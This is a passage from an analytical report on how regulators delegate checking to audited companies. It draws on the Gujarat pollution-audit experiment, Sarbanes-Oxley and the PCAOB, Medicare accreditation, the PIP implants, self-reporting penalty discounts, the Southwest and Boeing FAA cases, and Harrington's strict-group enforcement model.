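The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, and many probably remained over the limit. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

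About 30 per cent of plants in each group sent in no audit report in a given year, and the new rules did not change that. These plants may have included some of the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mainly from cleaner water and air. They warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which of the four changes did the work

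The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and the accuracy bonus, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their plants, though the researchers regard this evidence as tentative.

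The changes also depend on each other, so a regulator that copied only the cheapest one should not expect the same result. Paying auditors from a central fund achieves little if the plant can still choose a lenient one. An assigned auditor could still take money from the plant if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will be tempted to invent results.

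If the re-checks always detected a false reading, the formula above would require the auditor to lose at least four times as much as the plant for a 20 per cent re-check to prevent collusion. The experiment itself attached no penalty to inaccuracy in the first year, yet reports were already more honest. Auditors may have feared that the regulator would strike them off because of the re-checks, or plants may have been unwilling to pay much for a false report. Plants had been able to buy one for as little as $200 to $300, and a plant with an unfamiliar auditor may have found it awkward to negotiate for one.

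The results cover two years in one state, and the re-checkers might also have begun to collude if the scheme had lasted longer. Because of the results, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015. Random assignment would be harder for audits of a large company's accounts, because an auditor can take a year or more to learn how the business works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

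### An audit of the controls themselves

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. At that time the big accounting firms reviewed the quality of one another's work, and Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen came out a few weeks after the collapse.

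Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 covers a company's internal controls over its financial reports, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Each year management has to assess whether these controls work and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor then tests the controls and gives its own opinion.

The auditor starts with the accounts where a serious error is most likely, traces some transactions through the company's systems, and checks a sample of cases to see whether staff followed the procedure. It then judges how serious any failures are. A failure is a "material weakness" if it leaves a reasonable possibility that an important error in the accounts won't be caught in time. The company can have a material weakness even if this year's figures are correct. If there is one, management can't call the controls effective,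 and the auditor must give an adverse opinion.

The company still pays for the audit. The Act had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and made the lead partner hand over to a colleague after five years. Three former chairmen of the SEC also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

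Complying with section 404 was expensive in the first years. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion reported spending an average of $4.4 million on it in the first year. In 2007 regulators told auditors to concentrate on the riskiest controls. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that average costs had fallen from $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

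Smaller companies bore a heavier burden for their size. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the $75 million threshold at which section 404 first applied. He found that the section led companies to report profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but reduced the market value of small companies overall. Congress later exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's opinion, but not from management's assessment.

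Researchers have used that exemption to study what the auditor adds. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of those companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective, and the researchers estimated that the uncorrected problems lowered earnings by $719 million. The earnings estimate depends heavily on how well they could identify control weaknesses that companies hadn't disclosed.

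Auditors also miss many weak controls. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weakness at the time, though a weak control is much easier to recognize once it has failed.

### Who inspects the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended the big firms' practice of reviewing one another and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. Fees from public companies and brokers fund the board, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for money. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

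The board inspects firms with 100 or more public clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, partly by risk and partly at random, and examine the files. Their most serious finding is that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, which doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The board publishes these findings, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes them within a year.

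Inspection appears to improve audits. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that after inspectors criticized a firm's work on internal controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors. At least one firm has also cared enough about the results to cheat. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff had gone back over those files before the inspectors saw them.

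Researchers have looked to the board as a model for AI auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the board's experience to argue for a similar body, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors who don't depend financially on the companies they audit.

But the board's independence has come into question. In May 2025 Republicans on a House committee advanced a plan to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). The plan failed in the Senate. In July the board's chair resigned at the SEC chairman's request. By early February 2026 the SEC had removed four of the five members and sharply cut board members' pay, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, one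 of the four largest firms.

In August 2026 the board reported a sharp improvement at those four firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined in 2022 and again in 2023, in 20 per cent in 2024, and in 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young the figure fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a single year.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds that the four firms' combined improvement happened by chance at 1 in 14,000, and that Ernst & Young's did at 1 in 6,000. The firms' audits may have improved, as they had the year before, although the board did not publish a study of the reasons this time. Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits, or the firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the draft reports, which the law allows them to attempt.

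According to the blog post, the board may have removed some material from the draft reports. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but the 2026 reports were dated from 21 May to 22 July, which could mean that some firms contested theirs. This is speculation, as the post acknowledges, and the law keeps the drafts secret. The directors who hire an auditor can ask it what changed between the draft and the final report, but investors can't find out for themselves.

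In June Logothetis said that the board had to evolve or risk becoming obsolete, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026). The board still enforces its rules. In November it set up five specialized enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", and revoked more firms' registrations at once than ever before, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). The inspection results would be easier to judge if someone outside the board and the SEC re-examined a random sample of the audits that passed.

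### A second survey of the same hospital

An American hospital can qualify for Medicare payments by passing a survey by a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, which the hospital chooses and pays. For decades, state inspectors have checked the accreditors' work by surveying hospitals again for Medicare.

The GAO's comparison covered 500 hospitals from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them. The Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those hospitals, or 78 per cent.

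The way an agency calculates an outside auditor's error rate can hide the auditor's failures. Medicare divided the number of hospitals where an accreditor had missed deficiencies by the number of all hospitals in the sample, and accepted any rate under 20 per cent. Suppose state inspectors re-examine 100 hospitals and find serious deficiencies at 15, all of which the accreditor had passed. The accreditor's 15 per cent error rate is within the limit, even though it missed the deficiencies at all 15 hospitals. A better measure would divide the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed deficiencies by the number where inspectors found them.

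Medicare also had little power to act on the results. The 1965 law that created the programme named the Joint Commission, so officials could not take away its role. Congress removed that special status in 2008, and the commission now has to apply for approval like other accreditors.

In 2018 Medicare began testing a different method, in which government surveyors accompany the accreditor and watch it work. This removes the delay between the two surveys, but the accreditor knows that someone is watching.

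### The implants nobody opened

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. For years it filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required PIP to have an approved private body certify its quality system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German company, to do this.

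TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the European Court of Justice, and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or order tests on any implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the unapproved gel from the auditors. French health officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

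Nobody has shown that TÜV knew about the fraud, so this was probably not collusion of the kind Kofman and Lawarree describe. An auditor paid from a central fund who visited by appointment in the same way and read the same papers would have missed it too. A German patient who sued TÜV argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel for the implants it sold. PIP would have found it even harder to deceive a laboratory that tested a few implants from a hospital's stock.

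The courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have done more. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but they had to act on signs that something was wrong. German courts rejected the patient's claim. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent.

European rules now require certifiers to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of its devices. The manufacturer still chooses the certifier and pays its fees.

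## Getting the company to report its own faults

Workers at PIP knew about the industrial silicone long before French officials found it, because Mas had told them to hide it. A regulator that leaves the checking to a company has fewer people of its own looking for faults, so it depends more than most regulators on the company to report them. If the company gets a fine for reporting a fault and nothing in return, it has a reason to keep quiet.

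### A smaller fine for companies that confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed what a regulator gains by treating people who report themselves differently from those who don't. Suppose a company that breaks a rule and says nothing has a 5 per cent chance of a $20 million fine, which costs it $1 million on average. If the regulator offers a fixed fine of $990,000 to any company that comes forward, confessing is slightly cheaper. Breaking the rule still costs about $1 million, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

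The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. Say it oversees 1,000 companies and investigates 5 per cent of them at random, or 50, and 200 of the 1,000 break the rule each year. If all 200 violators report themselves, it investigates only 5 per cent of the other 800, or 40. The 200 small fines bring in $198 million, about as much as the average of $200 million it would have collected from ten large ones. Kaplow and Shavell count the certainty of the small fine as a further benefit, because a company that dislikes risk would rather lose $1 million for sure than take a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million.

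But the regulator has to keep up those 40 investigations even if it never finds anything. If it cut the rate to 2 per cent, a company that stayed silent would expect to lose only $400,000, and companies would stop confessing. Companies also differ in how well they can hide a violation. One with a 1 per cent chance of discovery expects to lose $200,000 by staying silent, so it won't pay $990,000 to confess. So most reports will come from companies that thought they would be caught anyway.

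The argument also depends on a company knowing when it has broken a rule. In a large company, management may find out only if it pays someone to check.

### When looking makes a company worse off

Under strict liability, a company answers for its employees' offences however hard it tried to prevent them. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, objected that this can punish companies for monitoring their staff. Suppose a company's employees commit two violations a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of bringing a $10 million fine. The expected fines come to $2 million a year. Monitoring would cut the violations to one a year, but the evidence it created would raise the chance of a fine to 40 per cent. The expected fines would double to $4 million, even though the employees committed half as many violations.

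A bigger fine doesn't help. With a $20 million fine, the company would expect to pay $4 million without monitoring and $8 million with it. Monitoring makes discovery four times as likely, so it would lower the company's expected fines only if it prevented more than three quarters of the violations.

Evidence can reach the government even if the company never reports anything. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings deter some fraud, but prosecutors can subpoena them to prove the fraud that still happens. A drug company that puts better locks on its warehouse deters theft without creating a record like this. Strict liability therefore encourages companies to install locks but sometimes discourages them from recording calls.

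The remedy is to make the fine depend on whether the company monitored. In the example above, a company that monitors has one violation and a 40 per cent chance of being fined for it, so its expected fines are below $2 million only if the fine is less than $5 million. If monitoring costs $400,000 a year, the fine must be below $4 million.

Arlen and Kraakman would still fine a company that monitors, charging it the harm divided by the probability of detection. A company that escaped all liability by monitoring would have less reason to prevent violations in other ways, and it could sell its products at prices that left out the harm they caused. If a violation does $1.4 million of harm and has a 40 percent chance of being detected, the fine is $3.5 million. The company then expects to pay $1.4 million in fines and $400,000 for monitoring, which is less than the $2 million it would lose by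 not monitoring. If monitoring were more expensive, the regulator could keep the $3.5 million fine and raise the one for companies that don't monitor.

Such a fine can also help convince employees that the company is monitoring them. Brokers may doubt that anyone listens to the recordings, since listening costs the company money and may uncover violations that would cost it more money. They have less reason to doubt it if the company would pay a much larger fine for not listening.

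Someone still has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough, or a company could earn the discount with a compliance manual and a few training videos. A court may set the standard too high or too low. A regulator that regularly inspects the internal control unit should be able to judge the monitoring better than a court that first hears of the unit after a scandal.

Arlen's objection also implies that Kaplow and Shavell's scheme needs a larger discount. Suppose that monitoring always reveals the one remaining violation. A company that has found the violation and hides it faces a 40 per cent chance of a $10 million fine, so it will report for any fine below $4 million. But before it monitors, the company compares the cost of monitoring and reporting with the $2 million it expects to lose by doing neither. If monitoring costs $400,000, it will monitor only if the fine for a reported violation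 is below $1.6 million. A fine of $3 million would therefore lead companies to report violations they found by chance, but discourage them from monitoring to find others.

### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA has offered discounts of this kind since the 1990s. Its civil penalties generally have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to take back whatever the company saved by not complying. According to the EPA, a company that finds a violation through a systematic search, and meets eight other conditions, does not pay the first part. If it found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, it pays a quarter of that part. The agency can recover the savings in either case.

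Suppose a company saved $200,000 by breaking a rule, and the penalty for the seriousness of the violation is $1 million. The company pays $1.2 million if the agency catches it. If an employee notices the fault by chance and the company reports it, the company pays at most $450,000. If the company's own audit uncovered the fault, it pays at most $200,000. The larger discount for a systematic search fits the arithmetic above, in which a company needs more of a discount to start looking for faults than to report those it already knows about.

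To qualify, the company must report the violation in writing within 21 days of any employee having an objectively reasonable basis for thinking that it may have occurred. The company must also report before a regulator would probably have found the problem, correct it within 60 days in most cases, and take steps to prevent another. Violations that caused serious actual harm don't qualify, and neither does a violation repeated at the same site within three years. A company that reports a crime and meets the relevant conditions can also avoid a recommendation for prosecution. Like the FDA with its testing laboratories, the EPA promises not to ask routinely for audit reports.

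The policy's condition that discovery be voluntary would cause trouble in a delegation. Violations found through legally required monitoring or auditing don't count as voluntary discoveries, and under delegated enforcement the law or the terms of the grant require the company's checks. A regulator that copied the policy word for word would therefore exclude most of what an internal control unit finds. A legal duty to report, such as some AI developers now have for safety incidents, doesn't by itself rule out a discount under the policy, though the company must meet the legal deadline if it is shorter than 21 days.

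Since 2015 companies have reported most civil violations through a website. A case can be resolved almost automatically if the company meets all the conditions and the breach is of the emergency-planning law, which mainly requires companies to tell local authorities about the chemicals they store. EPA said it would spot-check these reports, according to the National Law Review. For nearly all other violations, the website issues only an acknowledgement. EPA screens the report for crimes and imminent hazards, but decides whether the company qualifies for a discount only if it later considers enforcement. This is a weaker offer than Kaplow and Shavell's, in which a company that confesses knows what it will pay.

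Perhaps for this reason, companies have used the website mostly for the simpler cases. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) put the total at about 545 reports a year, more than half of them involving the emergency-planning law. Over the longer term, more than 10,000 companies and other bodies have reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. These figures don't show how many serious violations went unreported.

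The policy was still in force in June 2026, but the enforcement around it had changed. On 5 December 2025 the agency adopted a "compliance first" approach in its *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (2025). *EPA Adopts New Enforcement Approach Prioritizing Compliance Assistance and Communication* (Leopold, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift from prolonged investigations to quick resolution. The agency told its staff to use outreach, training and incentives for self-disclosure, according to Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Aligning with EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy* notes that some critics expect companies to face less accountability.

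The two parts of this approach may work against each other. A discount is worth having only if the company would otherwise risk the full penalty. If companies expect a friendly conversation when an inspector finds a violation, they gain little by reporting it first. It is too early to know whether that will happen, and simpler procedures could lead companies to report some violations they would previously have thought too much trouble to report.

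### Which companies keep their promises

A company that reports one violation may still neglect others. Under the audit policy, companies that report themselves also commit to preventing further violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which companies kept that commitment. Using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, they compared the later compliance of facilities that had committed to police themselves with that of facilities that had not.

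Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. These results are compatible, even though inspections are useful partly because penalties may follow. Inspections fall on the whole industry and continue after a company has made its promise, whereas a company threatened individually may promise mainly to make the threat go away.

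Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. This seriously limits delegation as a way to reform bad companies, because those are the ones a regulator would most like to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Because the companies were not randomly assigned, those that volunteered without a threat may already have cared more about compliance. If so, removing the threat from other companies would not improve their compliance. The findings also depend on violations that regulators recorded, and regulators don't find every violation.

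In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators moved enforcement away from facilities that had reported themselves. On average, those facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been reasonable. Taking it very far is still risky, because if close inspection is one reason companies keep their promises, a regulator that stops inspecting all companies that report themselves will eventually reward some for promises they no longer keep.

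### Southwest Airlines and the friendly supervisor

Even a prompt report achieves little if the official who receives it doesn't act. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The aircraft had made almost 60,000 flights without those inspections in the previous nine months.

Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline that reported a violation could avoid a fine if it had stopped the violation and agreed to fix the cause. Southwest reported a violation under the programme but kept the aircraft involved in service. They made another 1,451 flights over about nine days before the airline finished inspecting them. The inspections found cracks in six of the aircraft.

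The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance knew the aircraft were still flying and allowed it. He dealt with the airline's manager for regulatory compliance, a former FAA inspector who had once worked under him. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that this FAA office had repeatedly accepted Southwest's reports of missed safety directives without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying problem. The disclosure programme had let Southwest repeatedly avoid penalties for the same kind of failure. The EPA's exclusion of repeat violations is meant to prevent this, though an official still has to apply it.

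Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. The agency's investigators had confirmed the main facts by the spring of 2007, yet the FAA did not propose a fine until March 2008, shortly before both men testified at a House Transportation Committee hearing. The FAA sought $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

Larger discounts would not have helped here, because the airline had already reported itself. The weakness was that one supervisor could accept the report, judge whether the airline had met the conditions and decide what happened next. His staff could see the problem but had to report it to managers in the same organization.

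### Giving employees another way to report

A whistleblower channel lets an employee take information past a manager who wants to suppress it. It can also make companies more willing to confess. In the first example, a violation had a 5 per cent chance of discovery. If the company thinks that an employee might report the violation, and that this raises the chance to 10 per cent, the expected penalty for staying silent rises from $1 million to $2 million. The regulator could then charge almost $2 million for a confession, and the company would still confess.

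*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

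That difference suggests that money helps, though health care is unusual in other ways too, and the study could include only frauds that somebody eventually discovered. Money may be necessary because employees who report fraud suffer so much for it. Of those whose names became known, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties.

People who took part in a violation often know the most about it, but they have the most to lose by reporting it. In a theoretical study of corporate crime, Angelucci and Han point out that schemes for companies that report themselves often protect the employees involved, whereas schemes for employees who come forward alone are rare. Employees who took part may therefore be safest waiting for the company to confess, which it may never do.

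Some evidence also supports internal hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied employees' hotline reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent trouble, because a well-run company may both encourage complaints and get sued less. But it is a good reason for a regulator not to treat many internal complaints as a bad sign. If complaints suddenly stop, employees may have stopped trusting the hotline, as many at Boeing distrusted Speak Up.

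The whistleblowers at Southwest worked for the FAA, so a hotline at the airline would not have been enough. In 2012 Congress required the FAA to have an office outside the normal chain of command that investigates safety complaints from FAA employees and people in the industry. The same law barred former FAA inspectors, for two years after they left, from dealing with the agency on behalf of an airline they had overseen.

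### Moving inspectors around

Rotating supervisors can limit their ties to the airline they oversee. A supervisor new to the Southwest office would have had no old colleague at the airline to protect. After the 2008 hearing, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have limited a supervisor to five years overseeing the same airline, but it did not become law.

The best evidence that familiarity affects inspections comes from factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in 66 countries and found that auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some of those factories may have improved between visits, but the analysis took account of earlier audits and other differences between factories.

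They also found that more experienced and better trained teams recorded more violations. A regulator should therefore rotate experienced inspectors among similar companies instead of replacing them with beginners. This is easy with garment factories, which have much in common, but harder with a large airline or a manufacturer like Boeing, whose work takes much longer to learn.

A regulator can partly avoid that drawback by keeping the expert in place but not letting them decide alone. The inspector general recommended that a second FAA official review each voluntary disclosure before the agency accepted and closed it. At Southwest, that official would have needed to check only whether the 46 aircraft were still flying.

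## Taking the delegation back and removing people

A second official might have noticed that Southwest's aircraft were still flying, but the FAA would then have had to decide what to do with an airline whose promises it couldn't trust. A regulator in that position can take back some of the checking or try to get the people in charge removed. Regulators seldom do either because both are expensive and disruptive, so most of the effect has to come from companies believing that regulators might.

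### A stricter group for violators

In the 1980s, American factories seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although regulators hardly ever fined them. In Connecticut, officials issued about 800 violation notices in an average year and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, according to Heyes's survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000). The average penalty was $221, or less than $6 per notice issued.

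In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington showed how a regulator could get more compliance from small fines by sorting companies into two groups. The regulator rarely inspects the first group, but moves any violator it finds there into the second. It inspects the second group more often and fines violators, and a company it finds complying can return to the first group.

Suppose that complying costs a company 10 in each period and that the largest fine the law allows is 12. In the lenient group, a company has a 10 per cent chance of inspection in each period, and one caught violating pays no fine but moves to the strict group. There the chance is 50 per cent, and any company found complying returns to the lenient group. Companies discount the future slightly, so a cost of 1 in the next period counts as 0.9 today.

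The expected fine in the strict group is half of 12, or 6. A company that considered only the fine would never spend 10 to avoid it. But complying also gives the company an even chance of getting out. To see what that is worth, take a company that complies only when it is in the strict group. Let *L* be its expected future costs if it is now in the lenient group, and *S* its costs if it is in the strict one:

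*L* = 0.9 × (0.9*L* + 0.1*S*)

*S* = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5*L* + 0.5*S*)

The solution is about 14.1 for *L* and 29.7 for *S*, so a company is 15.6 better off in the lenient group. Complying in the strict group costs 4 more than the expected fine, but the company complies because the even chance of release is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 15.6, or about 7. It stops complying once it returns to the lenient group, because spending 10 there would only remove a 10 per cent chance of being moved to the strict group, which is worth about 1.4.

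In each period, a tenth of the companies in the lenient group move to the strict group, and half of those in the strict group move back. The group sizes stay constant when a sixth of all companies are in the strict group. So each company complies a sixth of the time, and no company ever pays a fine.

At these inspection rates, the fine alone would produce no compliance, so a compliance rate of one sixth is a gain. But a regulator could do better without the two groups. The scheme uses an average of one inspection per company every six periods. With the same number of inspections, the regulator could pick a fifth of the companies and inspect each of them in five periods out of six. The expected fine would then be 10, enough to make those companies comply all the time.

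### How hard it should be to get out

The regulator can improve the result by releasing companies more slowly. If a clean inspection led to release only 30 per cent of the time, companies would still find it worth complying while in the strict group, and they would spend 40 per cent of their time there. That takes more inspections, but the same number spent on a fixed set of companies would make only about 31 per cent of them comply. If the chance of release fell to 25 per cent, however, companies would do better to pay the fines, and none would comply.

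Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this on 114 Purdue University students, who earned a few dollars depending on their choices. In one version, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the strict group was 150. Students in that group broke the rule 37 per cent of the time when a clean inspection gave them a 90 per cent chance of release, and 81 per cent of the time when that chance was 10 per cent.

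Harrington's model predicted violation rates of zero and 100 per cent, so people respond more gradually than it assumes. The prospect of release also shouldn't have mattered when complying cost only 100, less than the expected fine, but violations in the strict group still rose from 18 to 49 per cent as release became unlikely. Students playing alone for small sums are a poor substitute for companies, but the experiment isolates the effect of the prospect of release, which real cases hardly ever do.

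A regulator could also add a third group that companies can never leave. In theory this cuts violations sharply, because companies will try hard to stay out of it. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes wrongly find a company in violation, every company eventually ends up in this group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period. Permanently withdrawing a delegation has the same drawback, and it also removes the company's incentive to improve in order to win the delegation back.

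Harrington's model also assumes that all companies are alike and that the regulator knows their costs. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that its results may not hold without those assumptions. The puzzle Harrington was trying to explain may also be smaller than it looked, because officials class a factory as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. Heyes cites an early study in which 65 per cent of sources of air pollution were in violation, though only 11 per cent of the time.

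The scheme also works only if the regulator can let off violators in the lenient group. Heyes notes that if private groups could sue those violators, compliance might fall, because a place in the lenient group would be worth less. This is a problem for Ayres and Braithwaite, who wanted a public-interest group to have the same right to prosecute as the regulator.

### High priority violators

The EPA has used something like a strict group for air pollution. It labels serious or repeat offenders "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. In 2011 a closed valve at a large Texas oil refinery caused a leak, and the refinery went on the list. The next year it had a small release similar to an earlier one, and the fine was twice as large as before. The refinery got off the list in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

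*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, if regulators fined all violators alike and collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher. To keep the damage where it was, they would have to collect more than six times as much.

An earlier version by Blundell and colleagues (2018) used records of almost every industrial plant in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. In that version, being on the list hurt an average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, on top of the fines it actually paid. This may reflect damage to its reputation and relations with neighbours. Investing in pollution control hurt as much as a fine of $480,000. A plant would have to stay on the list for 11 years before the label alone cost as much as the investment, so the label must work together with the higher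 fines and extra inspections. Making fines escalate even more steeply would have achieved little.

The economists simulated the flat system, which nobody has observed, using costs they inferred from each plant's behaviour under the existing rules. Their results still match Harrington's conclusion that a regulator with modest fines achieves more by concentrating them on companies with bad records, and they suggest that the gain in practice can be much larger than in the example above.

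### Boeing's airworthiness certificates

On 26 November 2019, prompted by the two crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing's unit members issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 on 15 February 2022, after long delays in deliveries. Boeing had found that the gaps between some sections of the 787's fuselage were larger than the design allowed.

From then on only FAA employees could issue these certificates. According to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), FAA employees had carried out more than 900 inspections by August 2023. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft to its own unit members at any time, however close the delivery date, but the FAA made the company schedule inspections in advance. As a side effect, this left less opportunity for the pressure that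 unit members had complained about.

In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing asked their superiors to return the authority to the company. The official who drafted the request had seen steady improvement in the aircraft. But when the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) analysed that official's data on the 737, it found that the average number of problems per inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or by nearly three over the whole period. For the 787, the OIG counted only three inspections, too few to show a trend.

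The rise didn't support the claim that Boeing's work was improving, although some of it could have come from inspectors learning where to look rather than from worse work. The managers who wanted to return the authority also didn't know that colleagues were still investigating complaints of pressure on unit members. Boeing had reported 34 such complaints, and 20 of them had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

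The auditors asked the FAA what Boeing had to do to get its authority back. The agency said it had criteria, but it couldn't produce them. In terms of Harrington's model, Boeing couldn't know its chance of release or what would improve it.

In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. A photograph from Boeing's factory showed the panel closed with bolts missing in three places. The FAA was certifying every 737 MAX itself when Boeing delivered this one in October 2023, so a government employee had passed the aircraft as fit to fly. But Boeing still controlled almost everything before that final certification, and an inspector can't check bolts behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft.

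After the accident, the FAA demanded an improvement plan within 90 days and limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month. The Department of Transportation OIG recommended that the agency set specific, measurable criteria for returning the certificates, with advice from the team that oversees Boeing's unit. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

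Cantwell's letter also describes a milder sanction. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's whole authorization for three years instead of the usual five, and listed improvements it wanted to confirm before the next renewal. In 2025 it renewed the authorization for another three years.

On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. One violation was that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of Boeing's unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member believed did not meet the standards. From 29 September the agency returned part of the unit's authority, letting it again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the FAA and the unit issuing them in alternate weeks.

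If the FAA and Boeing's unit alternate weeks and FAA inspectors keep finding more problems than the unit does, the unit is probably missing some. But Boeing knows whose week it is, and could hold back an aircraft with problems until its own staff were signing. The comparison would be more reliable if the FAA decided at random, on the day of inspection, who would inspect each aircraft.

### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

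On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down both working reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators were sleeping and playing video games in the control room. The commission had not closed a plant over staff behaviour before.

The NRC licensed the operators individually, and it later fined many of them as well as the company. The executives above them had no such licence for the NRC to take away. But the NRC could keep the reactors closed until it was satisfied with the company's plan for running them, and it judged the first plan inadequate because the plan did too little about senior management.

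The nuclear industry had its own inspectors too. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff, many of them borrowed from other companies, to evaluate each plant. The institute can't close a reactor. It relies on pressure from other chief executives, who know the public will blame all of them for an accident at any one plant. It had been warning Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom for several years, with little effect.

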